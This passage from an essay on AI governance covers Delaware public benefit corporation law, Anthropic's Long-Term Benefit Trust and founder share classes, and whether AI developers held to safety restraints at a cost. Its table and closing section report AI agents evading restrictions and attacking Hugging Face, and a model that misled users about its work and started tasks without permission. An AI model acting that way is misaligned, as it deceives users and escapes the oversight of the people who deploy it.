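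*Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, requires a public benefit corporation to follow ordinary corporate law except where these sections differ. Its charter must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than its shareholders in their role as shareholders. The benefit can be artistic, scientific, religious or of almost any other kind, and no official has to approve it.

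CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* quotes the public benefits that Anthropic and OpenAI chose. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI's is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The eyewear company Warby Parker promises to provide access to products and services that promote vision and eye health, which outsiders could partly check by counting the glasses it supplies. It is much harder to name an act that would clearly break either AI company's promise, since almost any product might benefit humanity in the long term.

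The main duty, set out in Section 365, is to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The section does not rank or assign weights to the three.

The same section protects directors who do the balancing badly. A director owes members of the public no duty based on their interest in the stated benefit or the company's effect on them. A decision that involves the balance satisfies the director's duties to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a director interested. A failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying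 damages for carelessness, so a director who neglected the public would rarely have to pay anything.

### What ordinary directors owe shareholders

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may benefit other people only as a means of benefiting shareholders. In the best-known case, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two men who controlled Craigslist, the classified advertising site, adopted a plan to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from enlarging its stake. They said they were protecting the site's culture of public service. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, struck the plan down and held that directors must seek "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". Courts still quote this passage, as Cook (2026) does in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

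This rule gives directors plenty of discretion in day-to-day decisions, because judges rarely second-guess an honest belief that a generous decision will pay off later. An ordinary AI company could delay a risky model on the ground that a disaster would ruin its business.

Directors have less discretion once they decide to sell control of the company. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 case, they must then seek the best price reasonably available, and they may not accept a lower bid on the grounds that the bidder would treat employees, customers or the public better.

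In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, UC Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the problem with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. This slightly oversimplifies the law, since *Revlon* applies to directors who have decided to sell, and a board that wants to stay independent has more freedom to refuse. Still, once Twitter was for sale, its directors could not have accepted a lower offer from a buyer they trusted more, as directors of a public benefit corporation could have done.

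A court first confirmed this on 29 July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. MPower urgently needed cash in January 2025, and two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would also turn nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares. The lenders would pay $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the company's 2021 funding round, and their holding would rise from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but the company didn't hold one, and a committee of independent directors approved the deal. Investors with nearly 30 per cent of the shares sued, mainly because they thought the committee should have searched harder for a better offer.

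Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the suit. He reasoned that directors who must balance three interests cannot also have a duty to pursue price alone, so *Revlon*'s duty to get the best price does not bind them. He left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than ordinary decisions. The investors had conceded that the committee was disinterested, and their complaint about the search concerned only one of the three interests. Cook read the "ordinary, sound judgment" condition as a bar on waste, and for a sale to be waste, the company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave".

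The status thus protected directors from their shareholders. No student was a party to the case, and the investors did not allege in their complaint that the deal harmed students.

### Why the status permits restraint more than it compels it

Imagine that testers at an AI company find that a new model could help criminals break into hospitals' computers, and that a three-month delay would cost $500 million. If the directors read the testers' report and discuss it, they are safe from a shareholder suit if they delay the model, and probably just as safe if they release it. The statute mainly regulates how directors decide, so it would expose them to a suit only if they decided without informing themselves, had a personal conflict, or made a decision so extreme that no sensible person would make it.

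In the post introducing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors, Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" balancing. It said that public benefit corporation status gave its board "legal latitude" but did not make directors accountable to anyone outside the company or align their incentives with the public's, so it created the trust. Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, likewise wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form "allows" the board to pursue all three interests.

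The latitude this status gives directors has some value. A cautious director can act on a concern for public safety without presenting it as a forecast of future profit, and one who prefers to sell the company to a responsible buyer can do so. Investors also have fair warning. CNA reports that Anthropic cautioned them in its stock market filing that its board may not resolve conflicts in their favour.

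But all of this helps only if the directors want to be cautious, and liberal distrust means not assuming that they do. The status gives nobody a veto. It also weakens an existing check, because shareholders in an ordinary company can hold directors to one measurable aim, while directors with three aims can defend almost any choice by appealing to one of them. Shklar worried about people who sincerely believe they are doing good. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity" and might not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

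A charter can impose a firmer duty than the statute does. OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, but that clause exists because California and Delaware insisted on it.

### Who can sue?

Under Section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

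Anthropic offered its shares at $83 in November 2026. At that price $2 million buys

2,000,000 ÷ 83 ≈ 24,096.4

so the plaintiffs need 24,097 shares. They can pool their holdings, and 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify. The market value on the day they sue is what counts, so they would need about half as many shares if the price doubled. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, of which 2 per cent would be $30 billion. Listing therefore makes it vastly easier for shareholders to sue. OpenAI was still private in November 2026, and 2 per cent of a company worth $1.25 trillion comes to about $25 billion, a stake that few investors besides the Foundation and Microsoft could have.

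The lower bar doesn't help people who own no stock. A hospital harmed by a released model could sue for its losses under other laws, but not over the directors' failure to balance the interests they must consider. It also couldn't easily gain that right by buying stock afterwards. Shareholders usually sue directors through a derivative action, a suit on the company's behalf, and Delaware requires them to have owned shares when the disputed act took place.

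Shareholders who qualify seldom have a reason to sue for the public, because winning would often mean lower profits. A charity or pension fund could buy $2 million of stock to acquire the right, and it would come closer to being an outside enforcer than anyone else the statute recognises. It would still have to get past the directors' protection, and Cook's opinion suggests how it might try. He criticised the MPower investors for arguing too late, and without evidence, that the committee had done no balancing, when they could have used their right as shareholders to inspect the company's records. A shareholder who obtained minutes in which the board never mentioned the public would have a stronger case, though the best result would probably be an order to reconsider, not damages.

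Nobody has won such a case. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there had been no direct case law on these companies before Cook's ruling, which came thirteen years after the statute. The narrow right to sue and the generous protection for directors are a likelier explanation for the few cases than most boards balancing well.

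### What must the company disclose?

A public benefit corporation must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement covers the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success in meeting the objectives. The board therefore both sets the standards and assesses the company against them. The law does not require an outside audit or publication of the statement, though a company's charter or bylaws may require both, as well as more frequent reports.

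Many other states require more than Delaware. According to *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, Delaware made outside evaluation optional, while those states had stricter rules. The Delaware minimum fails the test of who can see, since people outside the company have no right even to the company's own account of itself. OpenAI must publish an annual report, but again because of its settlement. Securities law also requires listed companies to disclose a great deal, and Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose much more once it is listed. These disclosures are meant for investors, so whether they cover risks to the public will depend largely on whether those risks could hurt the share price.

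### How a company drops the status

Before July 2020, a public benefit corporation needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding stock to delete or change its public benefit, or to merge in a way that would leave its shareholders with stock in an ordinary company, according to the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). Delaware then cut the requirement to a simple majority of outstanding shares, both for adopting the status and for leaving it, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). It also abolished the right of shareholders who opposed a conversion to cash out at a value set by a court.

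The change made it easier for a company to become a public benefit corporation. Veeva Systems, a listed software company, converted in 2021, though the new rule may not have been the reason. The change also made it easier to give up the status, because opponents now need half of the shares to block the move, up from just over a third. A company that had relied on the statute's two-thirds rule for its credibility lost that protection unless its own charter repeated it.

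Even a two-thirds vote requirement may be a weak barrier when shareholders stand to gain from removing a commitment. Allbirds, which made wool shoes and had a charter commitment to environmental conservation, announced in April 2026 that it would become an AI computing company. Its shares rose by 600 per cent that day, and it asked shareholders to remove the environmental commitment (Wahba, *From wool sneakers to GPUs*, 2026). The change needed two-thirds of the voting power (Quartr, *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary*). On 3 June the shareholders approved it by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038 (Allbirds, *Form 8-K*, 2026). The size of the required majority hardly mattered because the people voting were the ones who stood to gain. The statute gives no say in removing the restraint to anyone who would lose by its removal.

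xAI left with even less fuss. Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as that state's version of a public benefit corporation. The rules were stricter than Delaware's, since Nevada required an outsider to assess the company's impact every year and the company to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. State records show that xAI gave up the status in May 2024, MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported, citing CNBC. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission.

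xAI made no announcement. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the filings and accused the company of using the status for publicity, according to a summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion. xAI had never published an impact report. In May 2025, a year after the change, Musk's own lawyer was still describing xAI in court papers as a public benefit corporation. If the owner's lawyer did not notice, the status can hardly have been restraining much.

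### Has the status ever cost a company anything?

Statistics cannot yet show whether public benefit corporations behave better than other companies of their size. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to soon, and all the listed ones are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies that adopt the status were probably already more willing than most to give up some profit, so good behaviour afterwards would not prove that the law caused it. Each board also chooses its own measure of public benefit, which makes comparison harder.

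Individual cases are the better evidence for now, and they are not encouraging. Allbirds and xAI both dropped the status, Allbirds when it changed its business and xAI within about a year of adopting it. MPower kept it, but the dispute there was over who would own the company. None of the three gave up something valuable because the law required balancing. Some boards may have quietly turned down profitable but harmful products without leaving a public record, but restraint that outsiders don't know about can't reassure them.

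## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work, and who can override it?

Public benefit status lets directors put safety ahead of profit, so it matters a lot who picks the directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees from outside the company, picks most of them. The trustees had the right to fill one seat in 2023, and directors they chose first held a majority in April 2026. Seven months later Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq, on terms that gave the seven co-founders just over half of the general shareholder vote. How far the trust can restrain Anthropic now depends on how the trustees' powers interact with the founders'.

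### A shareholder with nothing to gain

In 2023 Anthropic justified the trust by arguing that the general public cannot bargain with a company over the harm it causes. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with the company directly, so they can demand terms that reflect how its conduct affects them, but the public has no contract with it. Corporate law does not solve this problem, because only shareholders may elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic expected the problem to be unusually serious in AI, where the harm to outsiders might include threats to national security or to humanity, and it thought the law had not yet adapted.

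Williamson's firms could refuse to deal until they had a hostage, but the people Anthropic was describing never get that chance. Anthropic's solution was to create "a different kind of stockholder" that would vote for directors but have no financial interest in the outcome. It did not want this stockholder to interfere in ordinary business, and it expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks. For example, they could make sure managers had reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers when they might otherwise have cared only about launching first.

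### The rules of 2023

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form Delaware permits in which trustees pursue an aim and there are no beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as the company's, including the duty to balance profit against the interests of the public. Because the trust has no beneficiaries, none can take the trustees to court, as a child can if trustees squander an inheritance.

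The trust has five voting trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety

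Anthropic selected the first trustees but cannot dismiss them. Trustees serve one-year terms, and those in office elect their successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, but the trustees make the decision. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the trust, compare this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors appoint one another.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove certain directors, which they do through a special kind of share called Class T. They were to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years in any event. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain decisions that could significantly change the company, which gives them time to object but no right to block those decisions.

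The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may decline for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. These are better terms than OpenAI's directors had in practice when ChatGPT came out, though the trustees still have to know what to ask for.

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". It wanted a structure that nobody could easily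 undo, but it also regarded the trust as an experiment and thought that such experiments rarely get everything right the first time.

Waldron would sympathise with Anthropic's reluctance to lock in an untested idea. But Anthropic gave the final decision to shareholders, who might profit a great deal from relaxing the rules.

### Unpublished terms and empty seats

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms and that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. Anthropic and its lawyers had disclosed in 2023 that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large that supermajority had to be. Without that number, outsiders could not tell how hard the trust was to override. One commenter on the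 post distinguished structures that are "ineffective by design" from those that look sound but fail in practice, and put the worry about Anthropic in the first group.

The seats also filled slowly. In December 2023 the trust had the right to fill one of five board seats, an Anthropic spokesperson told Big Technology in an article that TheWrap ran as *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Directors chosen by the trust did not form a majority until April 2026, according to Infobae's *Los fundadores de Anthropic piden quedarse con el 50% del voto* (2026), though that was within Anthropic's four-year deadline. Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not specify the fundraising milestones that would give the trust its seats sooner, so critics could not tell whether the trustees were still waiting for the power to appoint directors or already had it and weren't using it. By September 2026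 one of the board's seven seats was vacant again.

By late October 2026, only Shah remained of the original five trustees, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. Christiano, another of the original five, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

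Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' careers support this view. The trustees choose directors and judge their performance, which takes independence and courage as much as technical knowledge. But trustees who cannot interpret a safety evaluation themselves will depend on someone else to tell them when to worry, and that person may well work for Anthropic.

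### Five classes of share

Anthropic disclosed far more about the structure when it went public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. In September it asked its shareholders to approve new voting powers for the founders, and it published the prospectus on 26 October. Trading began on 19 November. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

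| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing the Class T directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | None |
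| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The general matters include electing every director who is not a Class T director. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, so two of Anthropic's largest backers have no ordinary vote. They can still have considerable influence, as Microsoft's part in the OpenAI crisis of 2023 showed.

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and five other co-founders. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Its voting weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues new stock, so nobody can dilute it.

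The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* put each founder's individual holding at 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the listing. Seven of those holdings come to 11.2 per cent, so if all seven vote together the founders control

50.1 + 11.2 = 61.3 per cent

The founders' economic stake is far smaller. Anthropic placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, in a fund for public benefit, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. The founders kept roughly 1.7 billion of these, or a tenth.

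Anthropic justifies the founders' Class F share by saying that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and without Class F they would lose votes as they gave, shifting control to investors who had made no such pledge. The share lets each founder keep a say after giving away as much as 98 per cent of their stock, according to Lichtenberg.

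This arrangement is a sensible answer to pressure from investors, but liberal distrust is directed at the stewards themselves. Dividing the vote among seven people is better than giving it to one, as Meta and SpaceX have more or less done with Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. But Madison relied on rivalry between those who shared power. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, and though that unity is admirable in a team, it makes them less useful as checks on one another.

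### Who chooses the seventh director?

Press accounts of the listing disagree about whether the trust controls a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trustees elect and remove most of the directors. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trustees directly elect only three of the seven. The other shareholders elect three, and the founders' 50.1 per cent decides those elections. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the AP expects the founders to control.

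Anthropic wrote on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the seats. The word "generally" allows for the exception that the Associated Press identified. Both accounts can be formally correct because the seventh director counts as one of the trust's, but the trustees have sole control of only three seats and share control of the one that would give them a majority.

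The trust's own power helps explain the founders' influence on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to run a listed company's nominating committee, but it exempts a company when one holder can elect most of its board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and it used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.com. She can therefore help decide who completes the board majority that the trustees elect.

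The trustees have no stake in Anthropic's profits, but the directors they choose may have one. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust chose as a director, holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price of $83. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Those sums may not affect his judgment, since he was already a billionaire, but Anthropic observed in 2023 that paying directors in stock tends to align them with shareholders' financial interests.

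### Dismissing the chief executive or stopping a release

The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic employees. A spokesperson said in 2023 that this would remain true once the trustees had filled all their board seats. Dismissing the chief executive takes a majority of the board, which is four votes under Delaware's ordinary rule if all seven directors attend.

Suppose the trustees conclude that Dario Amodei has hidden a dangerous test result, and they want the board to fire him. They can count on three of the four votes needed, because they can replace any of their three directors who refuses to act. The fourth must come from the seventh director or from a director elected by the founders' votes. If the seventh director sides with Amodei, the trustees need the nominating committee's consent to remove them. An empty seventh seat would also protect Amodei, because a tied vote fails.

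Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, similarly said the trust cannot determine everyday decisions, would "have to go through the effort of removing directors", and might not be able to remove a majority. He had more confidence in the publicity that a stock market listing brings.

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, saw the distance between the trustees and the chief executive as a strength. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, worried investors and clients asked Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said stability was a key aim but thought she could see a similar crisis happening there. Israel's answer was good news for investors and clients, but less so for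 anyone who wants a check on the chief executive, because the check is weaker if he is harder to dismiss.

Stopping a release is harder still. The trustees have no veto over models. The board could order a delay by the same majority that could dismiss the chief executive, but boards do not usually vote on each product. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the listing were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Accounts of the prospectus do not mention the committee having authority to halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

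The trust's three directors have a better chance of blocking what needs the board's approval, such as a merger or a large issue of shares. While the seventh seat is empty, they can defeat such a proposal by voting against it. This resembles the English Parliament's power over money, though using it would take a while to affect Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it will probably need more money eventually.

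### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz drew a blunter conclusion from the prospectus, writing that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. But "overrule" could mean several things.

The trust alone elects the three Class T directors. The founders cannot vote them out, because Class F shares carry no vote on those seats, and neither do the public's shares. To override the trustees, the founders would have to change the trust's powers. Under the 2023 rules, the directors lost their right to agree changes with the trustees once the trustees could elect a majority of the board. After that, the trust's powers could be changed only by agreement between the trustees and the shareholders, or by the failsafe vote of a supermajority of shareholders.

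A change with the trustees' consent would be easy for the founders to complete if it needed only an ordinary majority, since they would have the shareholders' side already. The failsafe is harder. If the Class F share counts in that vote, the founders start from 61.3 per cent and everyone else has 38.7 per cent. For a required supermajority of T per cent, the fraction of the other votes they would need is

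(T − 61.3) / 38.7

If the threshold T were two-thirds, they would need about 14 per cent of the other votes. They would need about 35 per cent if T were 75 per cent, and about 61 per cent if it were 85 per cent. These thresholds are illustrative because Anthropic gave no figures in 2023, and the calculations leave out Class E. The employees' shares could make up the difference if the trust's powers are among the "limited matters" on which they vote. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Anthropic planned to use employees' votes to break ties on some issues.

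Mowshowitz's reading fits these terms and is probably right about the direction of power. The founders' share also changed who could use the failsafe. Lawyers originally described it as a protection for shareholders, and the obvious danger was that investors would use it to remove a costly restraint. If Class F counts, no supermajority can now form without it, because the other votes total 49.9 per cent. If it does not count, the founders still have about 22 per cent of the Class A votes, enough to block a change that needed 80 per cent. The listing thus made the trust safer from outside investors but more exposed to the people who run the company.

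The employees would be the remaining obstacle to overriding the Trust. They might refuse to go along, and staff who joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety would have good reason to. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board. If Anthropic's trustees ever confronted a popular founder, the staff would be choosing between colleagues they knew and a committee that most of them had probably never met. They could also get their way without a formal vote by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did.

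### What happens when a special share lapses

The Class F share begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. To be eligible, a founder must keep a minimum holding. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, adds that a further 450 days must pass before Anthropic takes back the share without payment. The founders' control could therefore continue for nearly 18 months after their number fell below three. While exactly three remain, two of them can direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote, except on decisions that require more than a simple majority.

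After that, the Class A holders would elect the directors the trust does not choose, and the trust would keep its seats. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, and only one group would face election each year. Companies have often used this device to slow hostile takeovers. The trustees would probably gain power in these years, because founders would no longer decide who sat on the nominating committee. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. But the failsafe would pass back to ordinary investors, who have a clearer interest than the founders in relaxing a costly rule.

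The Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic planned for its loss in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions are a poor substitute for the trust, which Anthropic created because it thought public benefit status was not enough.

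### Who can hold the trust to its purpose?

The absence of beneficiaries matters if the trustees do their job badly. Morley and colleagues explained that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have owned a minimum share of Anthropic for a minimum period. Morley and colleagues did not state either minimum. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, even a 1 per cent stake would cost $15 billion, so a charity or a group of worried citizens is unlikely to qualify.

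Those who can enforce the trust have the wrong incentives. A large shareholder might sue trustees who sacrificed profit to safety, but would have little reason to sue trustees who allowed the release of a dangerous model. The company could also take action against the trustees, but an outsider would not want them answerable to the company they oversee. Because Anthropic is not a charity, no attorney general can step in as California's and Delaware's did at OpenAI. People whom an Anthropic model might harm have no right to enforce the trust.

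The trustees come closest to being outside enforcers. Anthropic chose only one of the current four, and if it refused to seat a director they elected, they could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to rule on the election, as any shareholder can. But this right covers only board seats, not the promise of responsible AI that the seats exist to protect. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' account mentions a duty to report to the public, so outsiders may not learn what the trustees asked for or whether Anthropic refused.

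The listing tested the structure to some extent, because Anthropic had to sell shares in a company whose board the buyers could not choose. Anthropic kept the trust and warned buyers that its purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Keeping the trust was probably a small sacrifice for the founders. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relayed a CNBC report, Anthropic also told investors that its governance could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult, which would suit founders who want to stay in charge.

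In 2023 Anthropic promised the trustees three of five board seats, and its description mentioned no need for anyone else's consent. When the company listed, they had sole control of three of seven. If the consent condition on the seventh seat was new, then under the 2023 rules either the trustees accepted it or a supermajority of shareholders imposed it. The trustees may have had good reasons to accept it, such as avoiding deadlock with the founders. But the first large change to the trust after it gained its majority seems to have made that majority depend on the consent of people the trust was meant to oversee.

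## Have these structures changed what AI developers do when restraint is costly?

The last of the five tests is whether a restraint held when the developer stood to lose money, time or its lead over competitors by keeping it. The table lists eleven decisions made under those conditions since 2023, and its last column shows who made each decision or defended it in public.

| Date | Developer | Action | Stated reason | Cost | Who decided or defended it |
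|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI | Promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research but reportedly never supplied it | None known for the shortfall | Keeping the promise would have taken chips from other work | Managers |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models | Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | A contract, then its place as a supplier | Amodei and other managers |
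| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removed its pledge to pause | Rivals would race ahead | None, though keeping the pledge might have cost its lead | Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Held back its Mythos model | Its skill at hacking | Part of a lead of several months | Amodei |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Managers |
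| August 2026 | Anthropic | Paused some higher-risk training | Security and alignment | Several weeks | Managers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | Agents evading restrictions | Unknown | Managers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty and unauthorised actions | An October launch | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |
| By September 2026 | Meta | Delayed a Muse model | Safety and security | Unknown | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive |
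| By October 2026 | OpenAI | Postponed its stock market listing | "Confident safety decisions" | Later access to public investors | Altman |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delayed training its next base model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | Amodei |

There is no public evidence that a nonprofit board, a safety committee or a group of trustees made or forced any of these decisions.

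### Two promises that gave way

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied that much and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned that month, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

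The team that was supposed to use the chips no longer existed, though a defender could point out that the four years had not run out. OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the company at the time, so its directors could have ordered the managers to hand the chips over. Nobody has said that they tried.

The promise Anthropic dropped was more formal. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more dangerous, and it used to include a commitment to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The newsletter writer itbb points out in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month. Anthropic replaced the commitment with goals it calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular reports on risk, and outside review in certain cases.

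Kaplan told TIME that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic developed the argument in a June paper, quoted in Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*. The company wrote that a slowdown would probably be good, but one that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. It said it would slow or pause if other leading companies and governments accepted the same conditions and their compliance could be verified. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, on the critical blog Tech Trenches, noted that this offer depends on what rivals do.

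The argument is serious, but it applied equally when Anthropic first made the pledge, since it had competitors then too. Anthropic may have hoped that rivals and governments would follow its example, and been disappointed. Even so, a commitment that ends when rivals don't copy it is different from the one Anthropic published, and outsiders who relied on the published one had no way to object.

The trust's directors were still a minority on Anthropic's board in February and became the majority two months later. They have not restored the pledge since, and there is no public evidence that they tried.

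The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Only two of the four have structures meant to restrain them. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

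### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks at first like the clearest sacrifice in the table. In late September, the company called off the model's release, which was due in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users accurately what it had done. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, adds that the model misled users more often than its predecessor and sometimes started tasks without permission. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, which was probably inconvenient.

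OpenAI gave up less than it seems. It kept the underlying model and plans to train it further, so most of the money it had spent was not wasted. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two more GPT-6 models the week before and promised others soon. The faults were also commercial problems, because a business that uses an AI agent to handle its accounts does not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A company that cared only about its customers might well have held the model back too.

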